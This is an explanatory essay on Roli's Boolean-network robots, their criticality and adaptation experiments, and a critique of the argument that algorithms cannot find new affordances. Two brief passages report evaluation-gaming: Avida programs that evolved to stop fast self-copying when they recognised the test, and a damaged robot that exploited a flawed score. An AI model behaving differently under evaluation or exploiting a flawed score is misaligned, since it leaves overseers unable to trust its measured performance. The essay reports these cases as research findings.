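# Andrea Roli's Boolean network robots and whether machines can find new affordances

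## How a Boolean network controls a robot

Andrea Roli, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, builds adaptive robots controlled by Boolean networks. These are sets of on/off switches that the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1969 as a model of how genes turn one another on and off. Roli, Kauffman and the biologist Johannes Jaeger also argue that no algorithm can find a new affordance. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) extends that claim to robots. How relevant are Roli's robots to the claim?

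An affordance is a possible use by an organism "of X to accomplish Y" (Kauffman and Roli, 2021, *What is consciousness?*). A screwdriver, for example, affords driving a screw, opening a can of paint, or wedging a door closed. A system's possibility space is the set of all configurations or behaviours that its definition allows. If a programmer lists only the first two uses of the screwdriver, the program's possibility space contains every plan made up of driving screws and opening cans, however long. A system is open-ended if it can keep extending its possibility space as well as searching it, as a person does when they first wedge a door with a screwdriver.

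### A network of three nodes

Each node of a Boolean network is either on (1) or off (0). A fixed logical rule computes the node's next state from the current states of a few nodes, called its inputs. For a node with k inputs, the rule is equivalent to a table with 2^k entries, one for each combination of input states. In the networks discussed here, all nodes update at the same time.

Consider a network with three nodes, A, B and C. At each update A becomes "B or C", B becomes "A and C", and C becomes "not A". If all three start at 0 (off), A stays off because B and C are both off, B stays off because A and C are both off, and C turns on because A is off. Written in the order A, B, C, the state changes from 000 to 001. Further updates give 101, 110, 100 and then 000, and the sequence repeats. Repetition is inevitable because a finite network has finitely many states and each state has exactly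 one successor. Researchers call the repeating sequence an attractor, or a fixed point if it has only one state. In this network, all eight possible starting states lead to the same cycle of five states.

When the network is in a robot, an obstacle sensor can set B to 1 before every update while an obstacle is near.

| Update | No obstacle | Obstacle near |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 101 |
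| 2 | 101 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 000 | 100 |

With the obstacle present, the updated state settles at 100. A motor that takes its signal from A ran for three steps in five on open ground, but now it runs steadily and pushes the robot into the obstacle. A motor that takes its signal from C stops, so the robot halts. The two robots have the same rules and wiring and differ only in their coupling, the assignment of a robot's sensors and motors to particular nodes of its network.

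The robots in Roli's experiments run the same loop on a larger scale. Braccini, Roli and colleagues (2022) describe it in *On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots*. Ten times a second, the robot reads its sensors, converts each reading to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold, overwrites the states of the input nodes with the results, updates the whole network once, and sets its motors from the output nodes. Each movement changes the next sensor readings, so the sequence of network states depends on the surroundings as much as on the rules.

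### Order, chaos and the critical line

In a random Boolean network, chance determines both the connections and the rules, so nobody has to write the rules of a large network by hand. Each node receives input from k randomly chosen nodes, and each entry in its rule table is 1 with probability p, called the bias. The connections and rules then stay fixed.

Such networks fall into three regimes, according to what happens when someone flips the state of a single node. In the ordered regime, the disturbance dies out. In the chaotic regime, it spreads through the network, so two nearly identical starting states lead to quite different sequences of states. In the critical regime, on the boundary between the two, the disturbance stays the same size on average.

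A short calculation, which Gershenson, in *Introduction to Random Boolean Networks*, credits to Bartolo Luque and Ricard Solé, locates the boundary. Flip one node and consider a second node that takes it as an input. The flip moves the second node to a different entry of its table. The old and new entries differ if one is 1 and the other 0, which has probability p(1−p) + (1−p)p, or 2p(1−p). A node feeds k others on average, so one flip causes about 2p(1−p)k changes at the next step. The disturbance neither grows nor shrinks when that number equals 1, which gives the critical line:

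k = 1 / (2p(1−p))

For p = 0.5 the formula gives k = 2. For p = 0.21 the denominator is 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.332, so k = 3.01. Networks with three inputs per node are therefore approximately critical at a bias of 0.21 and, by symmetry, at 0.79.

The Derrida parameter, named after the physicist Bernard Derrida, measures the same thing in an actual network. To calculate it, researchers copy the network's state, flip one node in the copy, update both versions once and count the nodes that differ, then average this count over many states and flipped nodes. The result is below 1 in ordered networks, 1 in critical ones and above 1 in chaotic ones. In the three-node network, flipping B in state 001 has no effect after one update, while flipping A in the same state leaves two nodes different. The average over all eight states and all three flips is exactly 1. For random networks with k = 3, the formula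 predicts 0.54 at a bias of 0.1, almost exactly 1 at 0.21, and 1.5 at 0.5. In robots whose networks kept their original structure, Braccini and colleagues measured values centred on roughly 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

The critical line describes averages over many networks, and a particular network may depart from it. Gershenson reports very high variation between networks drawn with the same k and p, and a boundary that shifts with network size. The boundary also depends on the kind of rule. *Stability of Linear Boolean Networks* (2022) puts the transition at an average of one input per node when all rules are linear. In a linear rule, flipping any one input flips the output, so a disturbance passes through a node with probability 1 instead of 2p(1−p), and a single input per node is enough to sustain it.

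In *Dynamical criticality*, Roli, Villani and colleagues (2015) describe the criticality hypothesis, the conjecture that systems at this boundary between order and disorder compute best and best balance robustness with flexibility. Kauffman proposed it for living systems, and Norman Packard, Christopher Langton and James Crutchfield proposed a parallel idea for computation. The reasoning is that an ordered network loses the effects of its inputs too quickly to do much with them, while a chaotic one reacts so erratically that the same input has no dependable effect.

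There is decent evidence for the hypothesis in random Boolean networks. The review describes work in which the information one node's state carries about another's next state is highest on the critical line, and other work in which critical networks best combine storing information with passing it on. The biological evidence is a little less specific. Braccini, Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity*, cite gene-activity data from a human cancer cell line that fit ordered or critical networks but not chaotic ones. Selection also doesn't always drive a system to the boundary. In experiments on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that all update by the same rule), the outcome depended on the evolutionary procedure and what it rewarded.

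### Design by variation and selection

Evolutionary robotics designs robot controllers or bodies by repeated variation and selection. A designer supplies an objective function, a score used to decide whether to keep or reject a change to the robot, and leaves the details of the controller to the search. Usually, a computer tests each controller in a population in simulation, discards the poor performers, and copies the rest with random changes to produce the next generation.

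*Applications of Biological Cell Models in Robotics* (Braccini, 2017) describes an example in which the score was survival. Each simulated robot had an energy level that rose when it ate and fell over time, and a robot whose energy reached zero left the population. After about 300 generations, the robots moved towards food. The rules of that simulation encoded a growth process that built the neural network steering the robot.

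Most of this work is finished before the robot goes into use. The search may alter the controller, the coupling or both, but the designer freezes the result once the robot performs well enough. Braccini, Roli and Kauffman call this offline design. In online adaptation, the robot's controller or couplings change by trial and error while it is operating. The robot tries a change for a while, compares scores, and keeps or reverses the change. The earliest Boolean network robots were designed offline, while Roli's later experiments use online adaptation.

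### The first Boolean network robots

In *On the design of Boolean network robots*, Roli, Manfroni and colleagues (2011) set out to show that a Boolean network could steer a robot. They used a standard task in evolutionary robotics. A robot starts near one corner of an arena one metre square and must drive towards a light in the opposite corner. At a random moment a sharp sound, like a hand clap, signals that the robot must drive away from the light from then on. The sound lasts a single time step, so the network has to keep some trace of it in its own state for the rest of the run.

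A companion paper, *Boolean network robotics*, gives the details. The network had 20 nodes with three inputs each. One node received the sound signal, four received the direction of the light in coded form, and two switched the left and right wheels on or off. The score was an error between 0 and 1,

E = α(1 − s₁) + (1 − α)(1 − s₂),

where s₁ is the share of time steps before the clap in which the robot moved towards the light, s₂ is the share after the clap in which it moved away, and α sets the weight of the two parts. With equal weights, a robot that only ever approaches the light has an error of about 0.5.

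The search was simple and kept one network instead of a population. At each iteration, the program flipped a random entry in a random node's rule table, ran the robot in simulation from 30 starting positions, and kept the flip if the error was no higher than before. Accepting equal scores let the network drift through changes that made no immediate difference. For the first 5,000 iterations, there was no clap and the robot only had to reach the light. The next 20,000 used the full task. At a random point in each run, the simulator turned the robot to a new heading, to favour networks that could recover.

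The procedure could not change the wiring, the coupling or the number of nodes. The 20 tables have eight entries each, 160 in all, so the search covered a space of 2^160 networks, or about 10^48. The designers had fixed this entire space, along with the score, before the first trial. They also drew the initial rules at a bias of 0.5, which for three inputs per node belongs to the chaotic regime, so the search began without any advantage from criticality.

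Four of the 30 runs produced a robot that could do the whole task. In the others, the robot learned to approach the light but not to leave it. A 13 per cent success rate is poor by engineering standards, but Roli and colleagues found it surprisingly high for such a crude method, and they did not claim that Boolean networks beat other controllers. They then transferred the best network to a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot built for teaching. The robot completed the task from different starting positions and with claps at different times, and it corrected its course when something moved it.

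In *Dynamical Properties of Artificially Evolved Boolean Network Robots*, Roli, Villani and colleagues (2015) repeated the training with 100 random starting networks to find out what separated the networks that succeeded from those that failed. About 30 learned both behaviours, about 60 could only approach the light, and about 10 could do neither. At intervals during training, they ran each robot from 1,000 starting conditions and recorded every state its network passed through.

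The number of distinct states in the successful networks fell while the robot only had to approach the light, then rose once the task changed at iteration 5,000. Roli and colleagues interpret the fall as generalisation, because a network that handles many situations with few states is treating similar situations alike, whereas one that needs a separate sequence of states for each starting position has only stored examples. The successful networks also gained fixed points, which are states that repeat for as long as the sensor inputs stay the same. Each fixed point works as a small unit of behaviour, such as turning right until the light reading changes. The number of fixed points hardly changed in the other two groups. One of the best networks had no working connection to its rear light sensor.

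The researchers' third measure was statistical complexity, C = H × D. H is the entropy of the visited states, which is high when a network spreads its time over many states. D is the disequilibrium, which is high when a few states dominate. C is low both for a network that never changes state and for one that moves between states at random. During training, C rose steadily in the successful networks and stayed almost flat in the rest.

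That pattern loosely fits the criticality hypothesis. The researchers compared the networks after sorting them by final performance, so the figures don't show whether complexity made the robots better or came along with mastering a harder task. They also measured complexity instead of the Derrida parameter, and they called the results preliminary because they had not yet tried other search methods or other ways of coding the sensors. The later online experiments tested the hypothesis more directly by starting with networks from known regimes and comparing how well they adapted.

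## New behaviour from an unchanged network

### Moving the sensors

In the first of these experiments, in 2020, Braccini and colleagues gave each simulated robot one random Boolean network for life and changed only which nodes received input from its sensors. Each robot had 24 proximity sensors around its rim and two motorised wheels. It had to drive as fast as possible around a square arena with a box in the middle, without hitting anything.

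1. The program picks two random nodes to switch the wheels on and off, and 24 other nodes to receive the sensor signals. The threshold for turning a reading into a 1 is 0.1.
2. The robot drives for 1,200 steps, or two minutes, and the program records its score.
3. The program moves between one and six sensors to other random nodes. The wheel nodes stay where they are.
4. The robot drives for another 1,200 steps. It keeps the new coupling only if it scores higher than before, and the program returns to step 3.

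A full run lasted 144,000 steps, enough for 120 such trials. The objective function gave each step a value of

F = (1 − d) × (1 − |v₁ − v₂|) × (v₁ + v₂)/2,

where d is the highest reading from any proximity sensor, between 0 and 1, and v₁ and v₂ are 1 if the left and right wheels are on and 0 if they are off. The first factor rewards distance from obstacles, the second straight driving and the third speed. As the wheels can only be on or off, the last two factors multiply to 1 when both wheels run and to 0 in every other case. A step therefore earns 1 − d if the robot drives straight ahead, and nothing if it turns or stands still. The score for a trial is the average over its steps. No robot can score 1 because every robot has to turn at the corners, and Braccini and colleagues counted anything above 0.7 as good.

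They tested networks of 100 and 1,000 nodes with three inputs per node, at biases of 0.1 and 0.9 (ordered), 0.21 and 0.79 (critical) and 0.5 (chaotic), with 1,000 replicas of each combination. The two wheel nodes always had a bias of 0.5, because otherwise robots with a high bias would have tended to drive all the time and robots with a low bias would have tended to stand still.

A large share of the robots reached a good score, and those whose networks had a bias of p = 0.21 did best. With 1,000 nodes, they did significantly better than robots at every other bias. With 100 nodes, they did significantly better than all the others except those with chaotic networks at p = 0.5.

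The other critical bias, 0.79, did not do well. Braccini and colleagues attribute this to the sensor coding, in which 1 means an obstacle. In open space the sensors hold most of their nodes at 0. This probably disturbs a network with p = 0.21 very little, since most of its nodes are at 0 anyway, but it works against the usual activity of a network with p = 0.79. When the researchers reversed the coding, so that 0 meant an obstacle and 0 also switched a wheel on, the results were mirrored and p = 0.79 did best.

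Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a random network with a bias of 0.21 produces one with a bias of 0.79, so the second experiment was essentially the first with the labels swapped, and a mirrored result was almost certain. The result confirms that the coding caused the asymmetry, but it isn't independent evidence for criticality. Both biases lie on the critical line, so criticality alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The data support the narrower claim that critical networks adapt best when their usual activity suits the sensor coding, though this is secure only for the larger networks.

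### One genotype, several behaviours

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of a single genotype to produce different phenotypes (observable forms or behaviours) in different environments. Braccini and colleagues treat the network as the robot's genotype and its overall behaviour as the phenotype. They call their result phenotypic plasticity because the robot adapts during its life in response to feedback from the environment, and only the way information reaches the network changes. They compare this adaptation to the development of an animal's senses.

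The comparison with plasticity fits the mechanism better than it fits the experiment. Plasticity means different behaviours in different environments, but these robots had one task in one arena. Magnini (2021), a master's thesis at Bologna, comes closer to plasticity because some of its random networks succeeded at more than one task with the same rules and connections.

### Three tasks and three ways of adapting

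In 2022 Braccini and colleagues examined whether the network needs to change at all if re-coupling works. They compared three ways of adapting on three tasks. The first task was again to drive straight and avoid obstacles. In the second, an invisible border divided the arena and a robot lost points for driving in the wrong half. In the third, the robot had to pick up a virtual object in a blue zone and put it down in a green zone, guided by a light above the green zone. It earned 50 points for each correct pick-up or delivery and lost 100 for releasing its hook anywhere else. The robot had no sensor to detect whether it was carrying anything, so the network had to keep some record of that in its own state.

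Robots in the first group changed their coupling, moving two inputs and one output after each trial. The second group mutated their networks by flipping 1 per cent of the entries in the rule tables and redirecting 1 per cent of the connections. The third group did both. A robot kept a change if its score was no worse. Each combination of task, method and bias had 50 runs with ten robots, and each robot went through 500 trials of 80 seconds, called epochs. All the runs were simulated, and the robots shared no information. The paper gives the network size as 1,000 nodes in the text but 100 in its parameter summary.

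To compare the groups, the researchers took the best score that each robot had reached by each epoch, averaged it over the robots and measured the area under the resulting curve. A large area means that the robots improved quickly, reached a high score, or both. The top five for each task were:

| Place | Avoiding obstacles | Staying in one half | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Re-coupling, p = 0.21 (28,432) | Both, p = 0.21 (23,303) | Re-coupling, p = 0.79 (35,406) |
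| 2 | Re-coupling, p = 0.79 (27,921) | Re-coupling, p = 0.21 (23,284) | Both, p = 0.79 (34,520) |
| 3 | Both, p = 0.79 (26,604) | Both, p = 0.79 (23,148) | Re-coupling, p = 0.21 (33,833) |
| 4 | Both, p = 0.21 (26,414) | Mutation, p = 0.79 (22,482) | Both, p = 0.21 (33,781) |
| 5 | Both, p = 0.1 (26,080) | Re-coupling, p = 0.79 (22,411) | Both, p = 0.1 (33,631) |

Critical networks took the first four places in every task, and mutation alone reached the top five only once. Re-coupling came first in two tasks and missed first place in the other by less than 0.1 per cent. So a critical network already contains enough varied behaviour for these tasks, and the robot only has to find where to connect its sensors and motors.

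The bias of 0.79, which did poorly in 2020, also succeeded this time, although 1 still meant an obstacle. The new robots merged their 24 proximity sensors into eight signals and could also move their motor nodes, and either change may have made the sensor coding matter less. The new result is better evidence for criticality than the mirrored one, because both critical biases succeeded under the same coding.

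But the advantage over ordered networks was small. The best ordered group finished 8 per cent behind the winner in the first task and 5 per cent behind in the third. When the researchers compared the highest score each robot reached, they found no clear winner between critical and ordered networks, though the critical ones did relatively better as the tasks became harder. Chaotic networks generally did badly whichever method the researchers used.

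Ordered networks did much better in the harder tasks when they could mutate, but mutation also changed their regime. The researchers measured the Derrida parameter, the average spread of a one-node disturbance, in the states each robot passed through during its best epoch. Networks that began as ordered moved towards the critical value of 1. In the third task, robots that started with ordered networks and used both methods had the second-best average rank. When the researchers regrouped the robots by measured regime, counting values from 0.7 to 1.3 as critical, those whose networks were still ordered ranked fifth.

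Selection may favour critical networks, or mutation may simply push ordered networks towards criticality. Randomly flipping 1 per cent of the table entries shrinks the gap between the bias and 0.5 by 2 per cent each time. If a robot kept every mutation, a network that started at p = 0.1 would pass the critical bias of 0.21 after about 16 epochs and reach 0.49, deep in the chaotic regime, after 200. Braccini and colleagues modelled this drift and also found a complete shift to chaos by epoch 200. The real networks stopped well short of that, so the researchers conclude that the objective function was shaping the result. This is persuasive evidence of selection against chaos, but weaker evidence of selection for criticality, because a network that drifts from order towards chaos will end up somewhere in between if selection stops it from getting there.

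### Adapting to damage

A robot that can re-couple its sensors might also cope with losing some of them. Braccini, Baldini and Roli tested this on a light-seeking task in *An investigation of graceful degradation in Boolean network robots* (2023). Each robot started with 0 to 24 of its light sensors not working and had 1,200 one-minute epochs to adapt, with 300 replicas for each type of damage. Robots with more faults generally finished further from the light, but the decline was gentle until most of the sensors had failed. Losing a few neighbouring sensors made almost no difference and sometimes helped.

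The researchers suggest that fewer working inputs leave fewer couplings to search. In *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, a doctoral thesis that Roli supervised, Baldini (2026) instead argues that the sensors on the robot's sides matter most because they are the first to detect that it is veering off course, and that a small patch of damage can't knock out both sides at once.

Some robots approached the light even when all 24 sensors delivered only noise or fixed values. The network received no information about the light, but the score was based on the robot's true distance from it, which the simulator supplied. Trial and error could therefore still select couplings that happened to drive the robot toward the light.

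In *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025) gave each robot 480 epochs to learn either obstacle avoidance or light-seeking, introduced a fault, and then gave it 480 more epochs. They generated 2,500 starting controllers, each with a network of 500 nodes and a bias of 0.79, and used the same set for every type and level of damage. Each robot alternated between trying a new coupling and using the best one it had found, and the researchers measured performance only in the epochs when it used the best one.

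They also removed every controller that had not learned the task before the damage. For obstacle avoidance, a robot needed an average score above 500 out of a possible 1,500. For light-seeking, it only had to get closer to the light on average. This second threshold was low. A robot driving straight at the light would cover 0.9 metres per epoch, and even the undamaged robots that passed averaged less than half of that. Removing the controllers that failed makes sense in a study of recovery, because a robot can't recover a skill it never had. But the results describe only the networks that could learn, and don't show how common such networks are.

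The faults affected the links between the controller and the rest of the robot. A faulty motor ran at half speed. A "blind" sensor no longer sent anything to the network, a "fixed" one always sent the same value, and a "random" one sent noise. Sensor faults affected groups of neighbouring sensors, from 3 up to all 24.

| Fault | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| One slow motor | Score rose | Modest recovery |
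| Two slow motors | Score fell and did not recover | Score fell and did not recover |
| Blind sensors | Large drop, slowest recovery | Best recovery with about half the sensors blind |
| Fixed sensors | Large drop, faster recovery | Recovery even with many faults |
| Random sensors | Smallest drop, almost full recovery | Largest drop, recovery only with few faults |

In light-seeking, robots with 12 or 15 blind sensors recovered much more than those with 3 or 24. This is probably because three faults did so little harm that there was hardly anything to recover, while 24 left the robot too little to work with. Sensors fixed at a constant value were easier to overcome than blind ones, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a constant signal is still useful because the robot can feed it to a node where it shifts the network's activity in a helpful direction. They could not explain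 why random signals were the mildest sensor fault in one task and the worst in the other.

The score rose with one slow motor because a robot with one slow wheel drives in a curve, which is a good way around a circuit. The objective function should have penalised turning, but it depended only on whether each motor was on, so it counted the curve as straight driving. With both motors slow, the robot no longer drove in a curve, so the benefit disappeared.

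For comparison, the researchers ran the same networks with the damage present from the start and a random coupling. These robots also had 480 epochs, and they ended up performing about as well as the robots that had learned before the damage. The robots with earlier learning reached that performance sooner, especially when the damage was slight and the task was obstacle avoidance, but their advantage was smaller in light-seeking. A coupling learned for a healthy body was therefore a useful starting point for a damaged one, and it did not trap the search among poor solutions.

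### What adaptation requires

Baldini draws these results together with experiments on other controllers, including artificial neural networks and networks of tiny conducting wires. The first requirement is self-evaluation, a reliable measure of how well the robot is doing. The robot always had one in the 2025 experiments, because the faults did not affect the readings used for scoring. A fault in the sensors can corrupt the score, leaving the robot no sound basis for choosing between couplings. Baldini regards this as an important limitation and sees few realistic solutions.

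The robot also has to re-evaluate its best coupling. Suppose a healthy robot scores 900 and then suffers damage that limits any coupling to 600. If 900 remains the score to beat, the robot will reject every improvement. The robots in the 2025 study therefore averaged the old score with the latest one each time they reused their best coupling. The score to beat then falls to at most 750 after one reuse and 675 after two, and before long a better coupling can replace the old one.

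Re-evaluation also protects against lucky scores. A robot that happens to start a trial facing open space may score well with a poor controller, a problem Baldini calls situationality. Longer trials make such errors less likely, but they leave time for fewer attempts. Baldini also recommends large changes when performance is poor and small ones when it is good, so the robot doesn't throw away a controller that nearly works.

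### What the robot searches

Take the smaller networks of the 2020 experiment. Two of the 100 nodes control the wheels, which leaves 98 for the sensors. If no two sensors share a node, the first has 98 possible places, the second 97, and so on down to 75 for the last. The number of couplings is

98 × 97 × … × 75 = 98!/74! ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁶.

A robot tried about 120 of the possible couplings. For networks of 1,000 nodes, there are about 7 × 10⁷¹. No designer could know in advance what most of them would do, but their number is finite, and the choice of network, sensors and wheel nodes fixes them all before the robot first moves. Mutation adds the couplings of other networks with the same number of nodes and connections, which are also finite in number.

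Braccini and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's space of possibilities is "not open-ended", unlike that of a chemical device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. The robot's possibilities are limited, they say, by the network's dynamics, the number of sensors and the ways of combining the two. In the same paper they say online adaptation could produce novelty, but they define novelty as behaviour that the designer's model of the robot would not have included. By that definition, a robot can do something new within the space its designer set, as long as the designer did not foresee it.

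People also wrote the objective function in all these experiments, and Baldini notes that human designers still have to do this. The robot with one slow wheel found an unexpected way to score well, but it could not discover that the score was wrong.

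## The argument that algorithms cannot find new affordances

The people who wrote that score could see that it was wrong and write a better one. Roli and colleagues say that two of the main obstacles to general intelligence in machines are choosing a measure of success and deciding which tasks are worth doing. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, they argue that no algorithm can overcome these obstacles.

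By an algorithm they mean any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whether or not the process ever finishes. General intelligence includes reasoning and learning, but also common sense, coping with ambiguity, setting one's own goals and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
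2. An algorithm works by deduction from what its designers have defined, so it can find only the uses that those definitions already contain, openly or implicitly.
3. Organisms do find new uses, because they have goals of their own.
4. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses.

They conclude that general intelligence is impossible within "the current algorithmic frame of AI research". Their conclusion covers computers and the robots they control, but not every possible machine.

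The fourth premise is the least controversial, and the dispute is about the other three. Somebody might plug a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a waxed rag, pushing it into the hole and holding it there with duct tape. None of these things was meant for mending ceilings, and a mind that could never improvise like this would hardly be general.

### Uses that nobody can list

An engine block is part of a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight knows that it is heavy, but can't infer anything about its corners from that. The possible uses also depend on what the user wants. A driver divides a car into an engine, wheels and so on, while someone who wants to fry eggs needs a hot engine block and can ignore the wheels. Because goals and circumstances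 keep changing, Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite rather than infinite.

A program doesn't need a list of uses to find one, so the argument is convincing only as a point about lists. A calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, without a stored table of sums. Similarly, a program that simulates collisions could discover that a metal corner breaks a coconut shell without an entry for coconuts. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) describes prompting a model to come up with everyday objects that could replace the usual tool, such as a coin for a screwdriver. However, the prompt also includes a graph of objects and their affordances, which a defender of the argument could fairly call a predefined list.

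Roli and colleagues compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They add that people can always extend a formal model to cover one more behaviour, but will never finish doing so. The comparison supports the claim that every program will miss some uses, which is also true of people. It doesn't show that a program can never find a new use, because an incomplete formal system can still yield new theorems.

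### What counts as already in the program

Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block. Its definitions would have to include that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues don't count the result as a new affordance, because those definitions already implied it.

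Disqualifying a program because of its implicit knowledge is too strict, since the same standard would disqualify people. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block for the first time probably already knows that hard corners break brittle things, but most people would still call it a discovery.

A fixed possibility space does not rule out novelty. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible texts of 1,000 characters. That set was fixed before anyone wrote a word, yet a good poem of that length can be new. Roli's robots also searched a finite space of couplings, but that alone doesn't settle whether they could find anything new.

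Roli and colleagues also consider reasoning that isn't deductive. Someone who sees many black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black, but they must already have the categories "raven" and "black". Similarly, a statistical program that improves engine blocks as paperweights will never learn that they can crack coconuts. This is a good objection to programs that work only with categories their designers wrote down. It is weaker against neural networks, which form internal categories during training that nobody specified, and against robots whose controllers change through contact with the world. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose the variables and the evaluation function, and that without a goal every accidental regularity would matter equally. The point about goals is stronger, but it concerns the third premise of the argument rather than the second.

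Programs can surprise their designers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects dozens of examples. One comes from Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop copying themselves during it.

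Roli and colleagues reply that surprise shows only the limits of the observer. A chess program may make a move that no human expected, but the move still follows from the program's rules. They argue that Avida's digital organisms can likewise exploit only what the simulation allows. This answer is fair, because surprise alone is poor evidence of open-endedness.

In *The Hiatus Between Organism and Machine Evolution*, Roli and Kauffman (2022) raise the objection that organisms also consist of particles that obey fixed laws. They accept that physicists can define in advance the space in which particles move. But they argue that in the living world the set of affordances can vary, and new ones appear unpredictably. No one looking at the particles of an early fish could have listed "swim bladder" as a future use for its lungs.

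This reply is reasonable, but it also helps those who think machines can find new affordances. If organisms can find new uses for things while their particles obey fixed laws, then the fixed rules governing a robot's bits don't by themselves prevent the robot from doing the same. The argument must therefore rest on some further difference between organisms and machines.

Kauffman and Roli look to physics for a difference between minds and algorithms. They propose that the mind is partly quantum and perceives affordances by turning quantum possibilities into actual events. Their evidence includes reports of telepathy, precognition and minds influencing random number generators, which most scientists reject. The 2022 paper with Jaeger doesn't depend on any of this, because its argument for a difference is based on biology.

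### Goals that come from staying alive

Organismal agency is an organism's capacity to pursue goals of its own that arise from maintaining itself. Roli and colleagues ground it in organisational closure, meaning that a system's constraints maintain one another. A constraint shapes a process without being changed by it on the same timescale. For example, enzymes speed up chemical reactions and come out unaltered, and blood vessels direct the flow of blood. But enzymes and vessels eventually wear out, and the processes that rebuild them depend on other constraints.

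*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the example of a cell. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. Conditions inside the cell allow the proteins to fold and assemble, and the cell keeps those conditions stable by controlling what crosses its membrane.

To be an agent, an organism must also regulate its own boundary and select among possible actions. A bacterium selects an action when it swims towards food, and it doesn't need a mind to do so. It must keep rebuilding itself, so things can go well or badly for it, and this gives it a goal that nobody assigned.

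Roli and colleagues contrast this with AI systems, whose outputs they say depend only on their inputs and never on the history of their own organisation. Taken literally, this is wrong. The first Boolean network robot responded differently to the same light before and after a clap, because its network kept a trace of the sound. A language model's answer depends on weights formed in training as well as on the latest question. The actual difference is that a cell produces the parts that carry its memory, whereas a robot's controller doesn't build or repair the chip it runs on.

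*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, August 2026) makes this contrast explicit. Sergio Rubin wrote the first draft, and Roli is credited with reviewing and editing, validation, funding and project administration. The paper describes closure as a circle of efficient causes, Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. An organism itself produces the causes that produce its parts.

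They apply the idea to language models that have memory, use tools and learn from human feedback. They call these features "engineered approximations of closure" because the models still depend on people for their objectives, hardware and energy. Information circulates through the models but doesn't rebuild them.

Rubin and colleagues call organisational closure non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can fully describe how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence. They accept that computers can simulate some aspects of life. Their claim is weaker than the 2022 paper's conclusion that computers can't reproduce all the behaviour of organisms, because a machine could lack closure and still behave as an organism does when it finds a new use for something.

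Their formal argument is less convincing. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues wrote a program that expresses closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model becomes uncomputable if every computation has to finish, because no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem). But the 2022 paper counts processes that never finish as algorithms, and the lack of a general procedure doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional, and they classify Kauffman's own version of closure, in which molecules catalyse one another's formation, as strongly computable.

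*A Matter of Time* (2026) also avoids a sharp boundary. It treats purpose that comes from a system's own organisation as one of several signs of agency, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

Even if only organisms have goals of their own, a machine might still find a new use for something while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

### The coconut robot

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them at a wall doesn't work, and the robot's only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But they ask how the robot would know that these properties matter and that the block's ability to slide to the left does not. The solution may also take several steps, and the early ones bring no visible progress. Roli and colleagues conclude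 that the robot can succeed only by luck, unless its programmers have already supplied the answer.

The robot already has its goal, so its problem is to find a way to reach it. Kauffman and Roli discuss the same robot and reach a softer conclusion, that it "can rarely find" such a series of new uses in the time available. How often it succeeds depends on what it already knows. Suppose the task takes five steps with 100 options at each. That makes 10 billion sequences, and trying one a minute would take about 19,000 years. If the robot, like a person, uses some knowledge of how objects behave to narrow each step to three options, only 243 sequences remain, and it can try them all in about four hours.

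Evolution does not need such knowledge. Kauffman and Roli write that organisms without conscious experience can only stumble on new affordances, which natural selection then preserves, and that this "works but it is slow". Their example is the swim bladder, which helps fish control their buoyancy and evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Could robots also find new uses through blind variation and selection?

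### Why robot evolution might fall short

Roli and Kauffman compare a computer simulation to a world of LEGO bricks. The bricks allow a huge number of constructions, but none in which two pieces meet at a 27-degree angle. Someone would have to break the rules with tape and a cutter to build that. They argue that evolution in nature keeps changing its rules, which a simulation cannot do.

This is a good description of simulated robots, including nearly all of Roli's own. Physical robots are a harder case because their parts can bend, break and wear in ways that no designer specified. Roli and Kauffman give five reasons why even these robots would not evolve as organisms do:

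| | Organisms | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Evolve along with the rest of the organism | Register and affect only what designers considered relevant |
| Agency | Organisms judge what is good or bad for them | Robots have no goals of their own |
| Creativity | Organisms can find new uses | Controllers that only compute cannot be creative |
| Evolutionary machinery | Evolves too, as when bacteria exchange genes | Follows fixed rules for variation and a fixed code |
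| Levels of organisation | Many, from molecules to communities | Few, with clearly separate parts and functions |

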